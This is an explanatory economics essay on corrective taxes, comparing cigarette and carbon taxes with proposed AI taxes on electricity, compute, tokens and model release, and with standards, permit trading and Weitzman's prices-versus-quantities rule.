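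Advocates of higher taxes can point to how little governments have done so far. Hefler (2024), in *Tobacco control policy and regulation from diverse perspectives and contexts*, reports an estimate that improvements in tax policy between 2014 and 2020 reduced world cigarette consumption by 3.27 percent, whereas the best policies could have reduced it by 20.74 percent. The larger number is a projection that assumes smokers would respond to big tax increases much as they have to small ones.

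There is less evidence on health itself. Smoking takes decades to kill, and people move between states in the meantime, so economists can rarely connect a particular tax to later deaths. Effects on babies appear sooner. An early study implied that women who quit smoking during pregnancy because of a tax had babies about 400 grams heavier, but work on larger tax increases in the 1990s put the gain at 189 grams. Simon found that a tax $1 higher during pregnancy reduced children's later school absences by 10 percent. This benefit goes to the child rather than the smoker, which matters for the argument over whether harm to the household counts as external.

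A corrective tax can be right even if buyers respond weakly to it. In the worked example, a $30 tax cut output by 30 units and recovered $450. If buyers had been a tenth as responsive, the right tax would still have been $30, but output would have fallen by only three units, for a gain of $45. Most of the damage would have continued, and the tax would mainly have moved money to the treasury. The economics blog Conversable Economist draws a similar conclusion from the cigarette evidence, that higher taxes raise revenue well but "don't do much to discourage smoking". This slightly overstates the case, because with an elasticity of −0.4, a tax that raised the price by half would cut consumption by roughly 15 percent.

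Cigarette taxes fall on people who keep smoking, who are disproportionately poor. In 2014 and 2015, the poorest American income group paid about 2.5 percent of its income in cigarette taxes, and the richest paid less than 0.1 percent. The National Cancer Institute and World Health Organization argue that higher taxes still narrow the health gap between rich and poor, because poorer smokers cut back more. DeCicca and colleagues find mixed evidence that they do. One study found poorer smokers somewhat more responsive than richer ones, and another found them about half as responsive. People who pay less tax because they gave up something they valued also aren't necessarily better off. But smokers who overlook the harm to themselves do gain something from the tax, which may offset part of its burden.

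### Pass-through

The law usually requires the manufacturer or distributor to pay a cigarette tax, and smokers notice it only if the price goes up. Pass-through is the share of the tax that is added to the price buyers pay. If pass-through is low, the tax reduces sellers' profits and gives buyers little reason to change their behavior.

Early studies found that cigarette prices rose by 3 to 26 percent more than the amount of the tax, partly because some smokers switched to more expensive brands. Suppose a cheap brand costs $2 a pack and an expensive one costs $6. A $2 tax raises the prices to $4 and $8, so the expensive brand now costs twice as much as the cheap one instead of three times as much. Some smokers then switch to the expensive brand, and the average price they pay rises by more than the tax.

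Scanner records of household purchases solve this problem because they identify the exact product. Harding, Leibtag and Lovenheim used them to follow the same products before and after tax changes, and found that about 85 cents of each extra dollar of tax reached the price, all of it within two weeks. Other recent estimates range from about 80 cents to the full dollar. Sellers therefore absorb little of the tax, as economists expect when firms can supply more or less of a product at about the same cost per unit.

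Pass-through is much lower where smokers can easily shop in a state with a lower tax. Households on the border with such a state paid only 49 cents more for each dollar of tax, and those ten miles away paid about two-thirds of a dollar more. Some smokers near the border had crossed it to buy cigarettes, and local shops had to compete with cheaper ones on the other side.

### Smoking each cigarette harder

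A smoker who buys fewer cigarettes can get more out of each one by smoking it longer or inhaling more deeply. Jérôme Adda and Francesca Cornaglia tested for this in *Taxes, Cigarette Consumption and Smoking Intensity* (2005), published in the *American Economic Review* in 2006. They used an American health survey that records how many cigarettes people smoke and measures their cotinine, a substance the body produces from nicotine. When taxes rose, people smoked fewer cigarettes, but their cotinine stayed about the same. Adda and Cornaglia concluded that smokers were drawing more nicotine from each cigarette. Because smoking more intensively is worse for health, they questioned whether raising the tax did much good.

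Abrevaya and Puzzello (2012), in a comment also titled *Taxes, Cigarette Consumption, and Smoking Intensity*, reanalyzed data from the same survey and years with a larger sample and more suitable standard errors. They concluded that the original findings "are not robust" and found little systematic evidence of compensation in any group of smokers. Few states in the sample had changed their taxes much between 1988 and 1994, so the data were too limited to estimate the effect precisely.

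In their reply, Adda and Cornaglia (2013) accepted the criticism of their standard errors and conceded a further mistake in timing, because they had matched many people with a tax that had not yet taken effect when the survey measured their smoking. They then extended the data to 2006, which raised the number of state-and-year combinations from 60 to 147. In the extended data, a 10 percent rise in the tax was associated with about 0.7 percent more cotinine per cigarette and only about 0.9 percent fewer cigarettes, so compensation offset most of the small reduction. The remaining fall in cotinine, 0.2 percent, was too small to distinguish from zero.

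Another explanation is that light smokers quit when the tax rises. The average cotinine per cigarette among the remaining smokers would then go up even if nobody smoked differently. Adda and Cornaglia checked this by looking only at people who had started smoking before age 17, who are less likely to quit, and found a slightly larger effect. Some compensation therefore probably occurs, but its size is uncertain.

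The harm from smoking depends on the number of packs multiplied by the smoke a person takes from each, but the tax raises only the cost of packs. If packs fall by 4 percent and the smoke from each rises by 3 percent, total smoke falls by only about 1 percent. A tax on a factory's product has the same weakness, because it gives the firm no reason to fit a filter. People respond to a tax by changing what it leaves out, and when those changes add to the harm, the tax achieves less than the fall in sales suggests.

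Some forms of the tax can give smokers other ways to avoid it. If the government charges 50 percent of the price instead of $2 a pack, the two brands above cost $3 and $9, and the gap between them grows from $4 to $6. A smoker can then avoid much of the tax by switching to the cheap brand, which is probably no safer. The National Cancer Institute and World Health Organization therefore prefer a fixed amount per pack, although inflation reduces its real value unless the government keeps raising it.

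### Taxing the safer product

The effect of a cigarette tax also depends on which other products smokers switch to. The National Cancer Institute and World Health Organization warn that if a government taxes only cigarettes, some users will move to other forms of tobacco and total use will fall by less. They advise raising taxes on all tobacco products together, which makes sense for products that do similar damage. The case is less clear for e-cigarettes, which deliver nicotine without the carbon monoxide and carcinogens that burning tobacco produces, and the two organizations called for more research on how to tax them.

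Minnesota became the first state to tax e-cigarettes in 2010, and in 2013 it raised the tax to 95 percent of the wholesale price. Saffer and colleagues compared Minnesota with a combination of other states, weighted so that smoking followed the same path as in Minnesota before the tax. They found that the tax raised the share of adults who smoked by almost one percentage point, or 5.4 percent of its earlier level, and lowered the share of smokers who quit by more than one point. Some people who would have switched to e-cigarettes apparently kept smoking.

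A British trial makes this explanation more plausible. Among smokers at stop-smoking clinics, 18 percent of those given e-cigarettes were off cigarettes a year later, compared with 9.9 percent of those given nicotine patches or similar products. But studies of shopping data have produced conflicting results. One found that e-cigarette sales rise when cigarettes become more expensive, another using the same data found no connection, and a third found that cigarette taxes reduce purchases of both. In the third study, only 0.4 percent of households bought any e-cigarettes in an average quarter, so its results may mostly reflect people who were just trying them.

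Whether the government should tax the safer product depends on how well it has already taxed the more dangerous one. Suppose that a pod of e-cigarette liquid does $1 of harm that a tax should cover, and that a pack of cigarettes still does $5 of harm beyond what its own tax covers. For each pod that people give up because of a tax, they smoke an extra 0.3 of a pack. The best tax on a pod is then

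$1 − 0.3 × $5 = −$0.50,

which is a subsidy. If the cigarette tax already covered all the harm from cigarettes, the switch would add no uncorrected harm and the best tax on a pod would be $1.

Teenage vaping makes it harder to predict how a tax on e-cigarettes would affect smoking. The share of American high-school students who had vaped in the past month rose from 11.7 percent in 2017 to 27.5 percent in 2019. The tax could reduce later smoking if vaping leads some teenagers to cigarettes, or increase it if vaping diverts teenagers who would otherwise have smoked. Students who vape are more likely to smoke afterwards, but they might have smoked anyway, and DeCicca and colleagues found that no study had dealt adequately with that problem.

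### What carbon prices have done

Governments put a price on carbon by taxing it or by issuing tradable permits. Either way, the charge depends on the carbon in each fuel, so a company can reduce what it owes by using less energy or changing fuels. For a review in *Nature Communications*, Döbbeling-Hildebrandt, Miersch and colleagues (2024) searched 16,748 articles for studies that compared actual emissions with estimated emissions without the carbon price. They found 80 studies, covering 21 schemes, and combined 483 estimates from those studies.

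On average, introducing a carbon price reduced emissions by 10.4 percent. In the 17 schemes where the reduction was statistically significant, it ranged from 5 to 21 percent. These figures are probably too high, again because of publication bias. A small study usually reaches statistical significance only if it overestimates the effect, so the small studies that get published tend to report effects that are too large. When Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues kept only the estimates with enough statistical power, about 30 percent of them, the average fell to 6.8 percent and the range to between 4 and 15 percent. The lower average is still well above the 0 to 2 percent in an earlier, much-cited review by Green, which did not put the results of different studies on a common scale.

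One might expect the schemes with the highest prices to have achieved the largest reductions, but they didn't.

| Scheme | Average price per tonne (2010 dollars) | Estimated reduction in emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Power stations in the north-eastern United States | $3 | 21% |
| Eight Chinese pilot schemes | below $8 | 13.1% |
| European Union trading scheme | $20 | 7.3% |
| British Columbia carbon tax | $18 | 5.4% |

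These are the estimates before the correction for publication bias. The price level and the sectors covered did not explain the differences between schemes, and the choice between a tax and permits made no clear difference. Location explained much more. In China, companies could probably cut emissions more cheaply, fuel taxes were lower to begin with, and companies may have taken even a low price as a sign that the government was serious. The north-eastern American scheme began around the time shale gas became cheap, which made it easy for power stations to burn less coal. Emissions fell considerably more there than in states outside the scheme, but a $3 price would be unlikely to achieve as much somewhere without cheap gas.

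These results are weak evidence that the price doesn't matter, because about 91 percent of the variation in prices was between schemes, which differ in many other ways, and only 9 percent was within schemes over time. Studies of fuel are more informative, and they show that price does affect use. In the long run, a 1 percent rise in the price of a fuel reduces its use by 0.31 to 0.85 percent, a response at least as strong as most estimates for cigarettes. Some research suggests that people respond more to a carbon tax than to an equal rise in the market price.

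Studies that covered more years after a carbon price began tended to find larger reductions in emissions. It is plausible that the effect grows over time, because companies need time to replace boilers and power stations, but most of the studies assumed a constant effect and so couldn't test this directly.

The evidence has large gaps. Of the 73 carbon prices in force in 2023, Döbbeling-Hildebrandt and colleagues found evaluations of only 20, though they also covered Australia's repealed scheme. Nearly half of the studies had a medium or high risk of bias, although leaving those out hardly changed the average estimated effect. Fewer than ten studies examined schemes with average prices above $30 a tonne. The search for studies ended in March 2022, and *Carbon pricing works*, a press release from the Potsdam climate institute (PIK), notes that the evidence does not yet reflect the recent rise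 in carbon prices. The studies therefore show that low prices reduce emissions modestly, but they do not establish how much a high price would reduce them.

### The conditions that made these taxes work

Both taxes have a base that a government can measure easily. Tax officials can count packs of cigarettes, and in most American states a stamp on the pack shows which state collected the tax. They can tax carbon when fuel is sold, without measuring what comes out of the chimney, because a fuel's carbon content largely determines how much carbon dioxide it will give off.

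The harm also has to rise and fall with the tax base. Carbon meets this condition almost exactly, since a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage to the climate wherever it comes from. A power station that switches from coal to gas to save tax therefore reduces the damage as well. It may also move production abroad, but that problem comes from where the tax applies. A pack of cigarettes is a much rougher measure of harm, which also depends on how deeply the smoker inhales and whether there are children in the room. Neither affects the tax. This is one reason to expect a carbon tax to reduce harm more than a cigarette tax that produces the same response.

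Finally, the harm from cigarettes and carbon emissions builds up slowly enough for governments to correct the tax rate. British Columbia introduced its carbon tax in steps, and tax increases in Sweden and the United Kingdom reduced emissions further. Economists could learn how people respond to these taxes only after different places had changed their rates at different times.

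## What a tax on AI would have to measure

Just as officials count packs of cigarettes and tonnes of carbon, they can count the electricity that data centres use, the chips they buy and the tokens that AI companies sell. But most of the harms people fear from AI don't rise and fall with any of these.

### Correcting harm or sharing the money

Faivre and Cen give three reasons to tax AI: to discourage harm, to redistribute the gains and to pay for oversight. These aims call for different taxes. A tax meant to discourage harm needs a base that rises with the harm and that firms can reduce. A tax meant to raise money works best on something firms can't easily reduce, such as unusually high profits, and its rate doesn't have to match any damage.

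Most current American proposals are mainly about money. Roll Call's *Artificial intelligence becomes ripe target for taxes* (2026) describes progressive politicians' plans, from token taxes to a charge on data centres' energy, as attempts to "spread the wealth" of the AI boom. Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would levy a one-time tax on large AI companies, paid in shares, to start a public fund. *An AI Tax Could Be the Great Equalizer America Needs* (Polcz and Bearer-Friend, 2026) also calls for a tax that would make the public a co-owner of AI.

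*34 Ways to Tax AI*, a Vanderbilt University paper by Ramzanali (2026), lists taxes on data centres, chips, data, AI companies and automation, along with general tax reforms. Ramzanali wants data centres to bear the costs they impose on their neighbours, which is a corrective aim, but he begins with the federal budget. He cites the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the figure that about three-quarters of federal revenue comes from taxes on labour. If AI shifts income from wages to capital, which is taxed more lightly, revenue will fall. Faivre and Cen report that Korinek and Lockwood consider replacing the lost revenue with taxes on consumption, capital, compute or tokens, among other things. This is a serious argument about how to fund government, but it would hold even if AI harmed nobody, so a tax rate chosen to replace lost payroll taxes would match the harm from one more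 token only by chance.

### Electricity and emissions

Pollution from data centres' power supply is the closest match to the harms that environmental taxes already cover. A power station emits the same carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour whatever a model uses the electricity for, and utilities already meter the power. A charge on electricity covers both the training and the use of models, in company-owned and rented data centres alike. The data centre's operator pays the tax and passes some of it on to developers and their customers.

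Virginia, which has more data centres than anywhere else, has passed what appears to be the first American tax on data centre electricity. Under the Virginia General Assembly's *Data center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026), operators pay 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour from July 2026 until the end of June 2028. The tax covers data centres whether or not they run AI, so officials don't have to separate AI from other computing. It also covers power that operators generate themselves, which closes one way to avoid it.

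However, it is a crude tax on pollution. Its main defect is that data centers will pay the same tax on solar power as on coal (Bacon's Rebellion, *Data Centers Will Pay Same Tax on Solar Power as on Coal*). The table compares the tax with the climate damage from each source of power, using rough emission rates and the US Environmental Protection Agency's 2023 estimate that a tonne of carbon dioxide does about $190 of damage.

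| Source of power | Carbon dioxide per kWh | Climate damage per kWh | Virginia tax per kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal | 1 kg | 19 cents | 1.1 cents |
| Natural gas | 0.4 kg | 7.6 cents | 1.1 cents |
| Solar or nuclear | almost none | almost none | 1.1 cents |

A tax on data centres' electricity, like other electricity taxes, gives nobody a reason to switch to cleaner power. A carbon tax on power stations would give them a reason, and it would treat data centres like every other customer.

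Virginia also caps the tax at $600 million a year and refunds anything above that to operators in proportion to what they paid. At 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, collections reach the cap once data centres use about 54.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year. Beyond that point, the industry's total tax stays the same however much electricity it uses. If consumption reached 109 billion kilowatt-hours, the average rate after refunds would be 0.55 cents. A single operator could still lower its own tax by using less, but the others would pay the difference.

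Virginia's data center energy consumption tax raised $25 million in its first collection (Kutner 2026, *Spanberger's new data center energy consumption tax nets $25 million*). By the end of October it had raised $91.4 million, including $66.5 million in October (Schmidt 2026, *Virginia runs $394 million ahead of revenue forecast through October*). The state expects $600 million by 30 June 2027, which would require about $64 million a month from November on, slightly less than it collected in October.

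Virginia still subsidises the same industry by exempting data-centre equipment from sales tax, according to Wingfield's *Virginia Preserves Data Center Tax Incentive, Adds New Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026). The legislature's auditors found that this exemption returned only 22 cents in state revenue for each dollar, according to Potomac Local News' *Virginia data center tax break returns 22 cents per $1* (2026). Federal law also subsidises the borrowing that pays for data centres, as Brookings' *The tax code already has an AI policy* points out. These subsidies encourage companies to build, so they offset at least part of the tax on the power the servers use.

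Revenue from taxing data centre electricity helps lower health insurance rates for 200,000 Virginians. Yancey (2026), in *Taxes from data center electricity helps lower health insurance rates*, warns that the state may come to want more data centres to keep that revenue.

A direct charge suits the cost of power lines better than a tax does. Virginia's regulators have ordered the utility Dominion Energy to shift transmission costs onto data centres. In *Virginia to offload more grid costs onto data centers*, Aton (2026) expects the change to move hundreds of millions of dollars in costs away from the public. Like Ohio's minimum payments for reserved capacity, the order makes data centres pay for equipment built to serve them. If those charges cover the full cost, an electricity tax shouldn't charge for it again.

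### Water

Utilities also meter water, and the operator would again pay the tax. But a gallon taken in a dry region does more damage than one taken where water is plentiful, so a uniform rate would be too low in some places and too high in others. A carbon dioxide tax doesn't have this problem, because a ton does the same harm wherever it is emitted.

Operators could respond to a water tax by using recycled water, which Faivre and Cen hope a tax would encourage. They could also switch to cooling systems that use less water but more electricity, which could increase pollution if the electricity comes from coal. Regulators would therefore need to set the two charges together. The negotiators' report behind Virginia's electricity tax called for studies of data centres' water use, a sensible step before choosing a rate.

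### Chips and compute

A government could tax AI chips when a company buys or imports them, or it could tax computing time when a developer rents it. Chips are physical and expensive, and relatively few companies buy them in large numbers. The compute used to train a model also roughly indicates how capable the model is, so compute is a better sign of danger than electricity or water use.

It is still a poor measure of harm. Most compute serves harmless purposes, and developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less of it. If the tax applied only to rented compute, large companies could avoid it by building their own data centres. Faivre and Cen suggest taxing internal use too, but that would require a fixed charge per unit, since a company doesn't pay itself a price. If the tax began at a certain size of model, developers would have a reason to stop just below it. (Training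 a model abroad is a further option.)

### Dearer compute and spending on safety

A tax on compute might also change how much care developers take, because safety research uses compute too. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) gives an early formal model in which developers race for a prize of fixed size. Each buys compute and divides it between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which reduces the chance of a disaster that would hurt all of them.

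Let *Xₚ* be the compute a developer spends on performance and *Xₛ* the compute it spends on safety. Its performance *p* and its odds *s* of not causing a disaster are

*p* = *B* · *Xₚ*ᵝ and *s* = *A* · *Xₛ*ᵅ · *p*⁻ᶿ,

where *A* and *B* are constants. The exponents β and α measure how quickly performance and safety improve with compute, and θ measures how much harder a model becomes to make safe as its performance rises. When developers are identical, a higher price of compute makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β.

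Suppose α and β are both ½, and a tax leads every developer to cut both uses of compute by three-quarters. Performance halves. The loss of safety research halves the odds of avoiding a disaster, but weaker models are easier to make safe, which raises the odds. If θ is 2, this increase is fourfold, so overall the odds double, and a developer that started with an 80 percent chance of avoiding a disaster would end with 89 percent. If θ is ½, the odds are multiplied by only 1.41, so overall they fall by about 29 percent, and the same developer would end with 74 percent.

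A compute tax could therefore make AI more dangerous, and Jensen and colleagues offer no estimate of θ that would show which case holds. Exempting safety research from the tax would help in principle, but developers use the same chips for safety research and ordinary research, and they would have a strong incentive to describe the ordinary research as safety research.

In the model, a subsidy that makes compute almost free for one developer brings the chance of a disaster close to zero, because rivals can no longer compete and the developer can concentrate on safety. A small subsidy can instead raise that chance, even if it goes to a developer that is somewhat more cautious than its rivals.

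These results rest on strong assumptions. Compute is the only input, so developers can't replace it with better researchers or data. The prize doesn't grow with performance, and nobody enters or leaves the race. Jensen and colleagues checked their claims numerically for many combinations of parameter values but did not prove them. The model also leaves out time, so it can't capture the extra years for safety research that supporters of a slowdown see as its main benefit.

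### Tokens and revenue

A token tax would apply to the use of a model rather than its training. In INET Oxford's *Token taxes as a mechanism for reducing AI-driven power concentration*, an abstract for a seminar in October 2026, Lucas Irwin defines it as a surcharge at the point of sale. He intends it to shift taxation from labour to capital, and he notes that many technical, economic and legal questions remain open. The AI company would probably collect the tax and its customers would pay much of it, as smokers do with cigarette taxes.

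Unlike a tonne of carbon, a token varies in size from one model to another, so a developer could lower its bill under a per-token tax by making each token longer. A tax on sales would miss customers who download a model and run it on their own computers. Faivre and Cen add that a tax on purchased AI services would encourage companies to develop AI internally, though they think few ordinary businesses would do so if the tax rate were low.

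A fixed charge per token would also push users towards the most powerful models. Suppose a small model costs 10 cents per million tokens and a large one costs $25. A tax of $1 per million tokens makes the small model 11 times as expensive but adds only 4 percent to the price of the large one. Fixed cigarette taxes similarly led some smokers to buy more expensive brands. For AI, the shift might increase the danger, because more capable models could usually do more harm.

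A tax on revenue avoids this by charging the same percentage on both. But many AI companies sell AI as part of something else, such as a search engine or office software, and they would try to attribute as much revenue as possible to the rest. Faivre and Cen suggest relying on what companies tell their customers, so that a firm advertising an AI product would owe the tax on it. Even then, revenue measures who gains from AI rather than who is harmed, so a developer that gives away a dangerous model would owe nothing. Profit is even less closely related to harm, and Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they aren't profitable.

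### Release of a model

None of Ramzanali's 34 taxes applies to the release of a model, although the decision to release often creates the risk of misuse. A tax on release would fall on the developer, who can test the model, add safeguards or decide not to release it. A company that shares a model with a few trusted customers creates less risk of misuse than one that publishes it for anyone to download, so the tax could be lower for limited release.

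Developers would then argue about what counts as a release. They could present a new model as an update to an old one, or use it only inside the company, where it might still cause an accident. Faivre and Cen also discuss lower taxes for systems that do well on safety tests. That would reward care more directly than a charge on tokens would, but it would also reward developers for training models to pass the tests. The government would still have to decide the size of the charge.

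### Why catastrophic risk fits worst

A tax on tokens would apply the same rate to editing a letter as to planning an attack. Suppose one conversation in a billion helps someone carry out an attack that costs other people $100 million. The average external cost is then 10 cents a conversation, but a 10-cent tax would discourage only some of the harmless users, because the attacker would hardly notice it. Since almost none of the people who respond to the price are attackers, the best single rate is close to zero despite the large average harm.

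A charge on release would at least affect the developer's decision, but setting the rate requires an estimate of the damage. For climate change, that estimate is the social cost of carbon, the total damage done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide. It is also disputed. The first Trump administration used values between $1 and $7 a tonne, while the Environmental Protection Agency later estimated it at about $190.

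Much of that gap arises because the lower figures count only damage inside the United States and give less weight to the future. Anyone who disagrees with those choices can change them and recalculate, using records of how heat affects crops, health and work. The estimates are uncertain, but new evidence can improve them.

People disagree about whether an AI disaster will happen at all. Suppose a disaster would cost other people $10 trillion. If releasing a model raises the probability of that disaster by 0.1 percentage points, the right charge is $10 billion. If it raises the probability by 5 percentage points, the right charge is $500 billion. Informed people could defend either estimate, and there is no record of past AI disasters to show who is right.

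The two charges would also be different policies in practice. A large developer might pay $10 billion and release the model, but a charge of $500 billion would amount to a ban. A regulator who has to choose between them is really deciding whether to allow the release, and could make that decision openly, by judging the evidence about the particular model. (A tax can also fail when developers and regulators hold different beliefs about the danger, which is part of the case for testing before release.)

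### The case for taxing anyway

An imperfect tax could still pay for oversight. Faivre and Cen report that Congress gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops methods for testing AI, at least $55 million for AI research in the 2026 budget year. Virginia's tax raised more than that in October alone. Tobacco manufacturers already pay fees that help fund regulation by the FDA. But legislators can spend the money from a tax on something else unless the law reserves it for oversight. Virginia's goes into the state's general fund. A government that only wants to pay inspectors could charge developers a modest fee without claiming that the fee corrects any harm.

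People who think AI is advancing too fast might welcome a tax because it would slow growth. Faivre and Cen consider slower growth a drawback, since it would delay useful products along with dangerous ones. A small tax probably wouldn't slow AI much. If an AI chip and its cooling draw 1.5 kilowatts and the chip rents for $2 an hour, Virginia's tax adds less than 2 cents an hour, or under 1 percent. A tax high enough to slow AI would give companies a much stronger reason to leave, and the industry had long defended its tax breaks in Virginia by threatening to leave, according to E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers*.

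Governments already have tax offices, auditors and penalties, whereas many proposals for testing AI depend on agencies and methods that barely exist. This is an advantage for a tax on electricity, which utilities can add to their bills. It helps less with harms that nobody can measure, because an auditor can check how many tokens a company sold but not how much danger those tokens created.

Faivre and Cen argue that a government unsure of the damage can set the rate low and still collect revenue. That is reasonable for carbon, since nearly every tonne does some harm and even a low tax reduces emissions. The argument is less convincing for tokens, because many uses of AI do no harm to others and some benefit them, so even a small tax could discourage more good than harm.

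The strongest argument for a tax may be political. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the US Senate to overcome a filibuster, but tax laws can pass with a simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation. Under that procedure, senators can strike out provisions that affect the budget only incidentally. Congress could probably pass a token tax this way, but not a requirement that developers test their models before release.

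## Standards, permits and the choice between prices and quantities

A government that can't settle on a tax rate can limit the harmful activity directly. It can tell firms what equipment to use (a technology standard) or what result to reach (a performance standard), or it can issue a fixed number of permits and let firms trade them. Economists have usually found uniform standards more expensive than taxes or permits, because some firms can cut pollution much more cheaply than others.

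### Two power stations

Suppose two power stations each emit 100 tonnes of a pollutant, and the government wants to remove 60 tonnes in total. At station A, the first tonne costs almost nothing to remove, and the cost rises by $1 with each further tonne. At station B, the cost rises by $5 with each further tonne.

Under a uniform standard, each station removes 30 tonnes. This costs A $450 and B $2,250, for a total of $2,700. The thirtieth tonne costs $30 at A and $150 at B, so shifting one tonne from B to A saves about $120. Further shifts save money until the last tonne costs the same at both stations, which is $50 when A removes 50 tonnes and B removes 10. The total cost is then $1,500, or 44 percent less for the same reduction.

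A tax of $50 a tonne produces this result, because each station removes every tonne that costs less than the tax. Tradable permits produce it too. If each station receives 70 permits, A removes 50 tonnes and sells its 20 spare permits to B for $50 each. After the sale, A has spent a net $250 instead of $450, and B has spent $1,250 instead of $2,250. The government doesn't need to know which station has the lower costs.

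The saving comes entirely from the difference in the stations' costs. If their costs were the same, the uniform standard would already be the cheapest policy. Trading would also save nothing if the government wanted to remove all 200 tonnes, because both stations would have to stop emitting. This is why Goulder and Parry expect the advantage of taxes and permits to shrink as the required reduction approaches 100 percent.

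### Where a standard does better

Taxes and permits require someone to measure the harm, or something close to it. For cars, governments limit emissions per mile and test each model, rather than measuring the exhaust from every car on every trip. These limits led carmakers to fit catalytic converters. They give nobody a reason to drive less, but they are far easier to enforce than a tax on exhaust.

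Standards also suit pollution that harms people near its source. When station B buys 20 permits, people living nearby breathe the pollution from 20 more tonnes than under the uniform standard. This doesn't matter for carbon dioxide, but with a poison that settles near the chimney, the added harm could matter more than the money saved.

Tobacco smoke at work is local and hard to measure. A cigarette tax is the same wherever the cigarette is smoked, but a law about where people may smoke can target the places where others have to breathe the smoke. California extended its workplace law to bars in January 1998. *Bartenders' Respiratory Health After Establishment of Smoke-Free Bars and Taverns* (Eisner, Smith and Blanc, 1998) examined 53 San Francisco bartenders before and after the change. Their median exposure to smoke at work fell from 28 hours a week to 2. Of the 39 who had respiratory symptoms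 beforehand, 23 no longer had them at the follow-up. The study had no comparison group, and people who expect to feel better may report fewer symptoms, but the bartenders' lung function also improved.

The evidence that smoking bans reduce heart disease is less settled. Pell and colleagues (2008), in *Smoke-free Legislation and Hospitalizations for Acute Coronary Syndrome*, counted patients at nine Scottish hospitals before and after Scotland's 2006 smoking ban. Admissions for heart attacks and related conditions fell by 17 percent, compared with 4 percent in England, which did not yet have a ban. Nonsmokers accounted for about two-thirds of the drop. But Shetty and colleagues (2011), in *Changes in U.S. Hospitalization and Mortality Rates Following Smoking Bans*, found no statistically significant decline in heart attacks across the United States. In small areas, large increases after a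 ban were about as common as the large decreases in published studies. England later introduced its own ban, and Sims and colleagues attributed a 2.4 percent fall in emergency heart-attack admissions to it. An effect of a few percent seems more plausible than the Scottish figure.

Smokers can also respond to a ban by smoking somewhere else. Adda and Cornaglia (2010), whose work on smoking intensity had raised a similar problem for taxes, found that bans in American bars and restaurants seemed to increase young children's exposure to smoke, presumably because their parents smoked more at home. Carpenter, Postolek and Warman (2011) found that local laws in Canada reduced exposure in public places and left exposure at home about the same. The laws clearly protect bar staff, but their effect on smokers' families is uncertain.

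### The market in sulphur dioxide

The US Congress created the best-known permit market in 1990 to reduce acid rain caused by sulphur dioxide from coal-fired power stations hundreds of miles upwind. The law aimed to cut annual emissions to 10 million tons below their 1980 level. It covered 263 of the dirtiest generating units from 1995 and nearly all sizeable fossil-fuel units from 2000, with an eventual cap of 8.95 million tons a year. Firms received most of their permits free, based on how much fuel they burned in the mid-1980s, and could trade permits or save them for later. Monitors in the chimneys recorded emissions continuously. A firm without enough permits owed $2,000 for each excess ton, adjusted for inflation, and had to make up the shortfall the following year.

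*The SO₂ Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2013) reports that power stations' sulphur dioxide emissions fell by 36 percent between 1990 and 2004, while the electricity they generated from coal rose by 25 percent. It also reports estimates that the trading programme cost 15 to 90 percent less than other ways of regulating the same emissions. The range is wide partly because researchers compared the programme with different alternatives.

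Trading accounts for only part of the fall in costs. *Sulfur Dioxide Control by Electric Utilities* (Carlson et al., 2000) estimated that trading could eventually save $700 million to $800 million a year compared with a uniform emission rate, but that firms missed most of the possible gains in the first two years. Costs fell largely because low-sulphur coal became cheaper. Railway deregulation contributed by making it cheaper to haul coal from Wyoming. Firms could have used low-sulphur coal instead of scrubbers under a performance standard, but not under a rule requiring every power station to install a scrubber.

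The market also treated all tons of emissions as equal, although some did more harm than others. *The Impact of Trading on the Costs and Benefits of the Acid Rain Program* (Chan and colleagues, 2018) estimates that trading saved only about $200 million in 2002. It also finds that trading moved emissions from western power stations to eastern ones, which had more people downwind, and increased the damage to health by more than $2 billion compared with a scenario without trading. The programme as a whole was still well worth having, since by one estimate for 2010 its benefits were $122 billion a year and its costs $3 billion. But a system with higher prices for emissions near cities would probably have done better.

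The attempt to deal with this problem destroyed the market. Permit prices rose above $1,500 a ton in late 2005 as firms prepared for tighter federal rules on pollution that crosses state borders. In 2008 a court struck those rules down, partly because region-wide trading could not guarantee that each state would stop harming its neighbours. The replacement rules, issued in 2011, set limits for each state and required new permits. By 2012 the old permits sold for less than a dollar. Emissions kept falling, but firms that had cut emissions early and saved their permits lost almost all the gain they had expected.

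### Weitzman's rule

With perfect information, a tax and a cap lead to the same reduction. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), the economist Martin Weitzman asked which is better when the government must choose before it knows what reductions will cost. A tax fixes the cost of the last tonne removed but leaves total emissions uncertain, and a cap does the reverse.

Let *c* be the slope of marginal cost, or how much more each further tonne costs to remove than the one before. Let *b* be the slope of marginal benefit, or how much less each further tonne is worth removing. Suppose the government has set either policy at its best guess, where it expects marginal cost to equal marginal benefit, and then a shock θ raises the cost of removing every tonne.

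Under a cap, the reduction stays the same. Under a tax, firms remove θ/*c* fewer tonnes, because the last tonne then costs the same as the tax again. The first tonne they skip would have cost θ more than it was worth, and this gap shrinks by *b* + *c* with each further tonne. The gain from the tax's flexibility is therefore

θ × (θ/*c*) − ½(*b* + *c*)(θ/*c*)² = θ²(*c* − *b*)/(2*c*²).

If σ² is the variance of the shock, the average advantage of the tax is

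σ²(*c* − *b*)/(2*c*²).

Suppose *c* is 2 and costs are equally likely to turn out $2 higher or $2 lower than expected, so σ² is 4. Under a tax, firms adjust by one tonne in either case, and whether that is too much depends on *b*.

| Slope of marginal benefit, *b* | Best adjustment | Adjustment under a tax | Adjustment under a cap | Average advantage of the tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 tonnes | 1 tonne | 0 | +$0.50 |
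| 10 | 0.17 tonnes | 1 tonne | 0 | −$4.00 |

When *b* is 1, the tax comes closer to the best result. When *b* is 10, a small change in tonnage greatly changes the harm, so it's better to fix the quantity and accept whatever meeting it costs. In the original smoke example, every unit did the same damage, so *b* was zero and the tax always did better.

Many economists prefer a carbon tax because the damage from another tonne of carbon dioxide hardly depends on how much the world emits that year. One year's emissions add little to the carbon dioxide already in the air.

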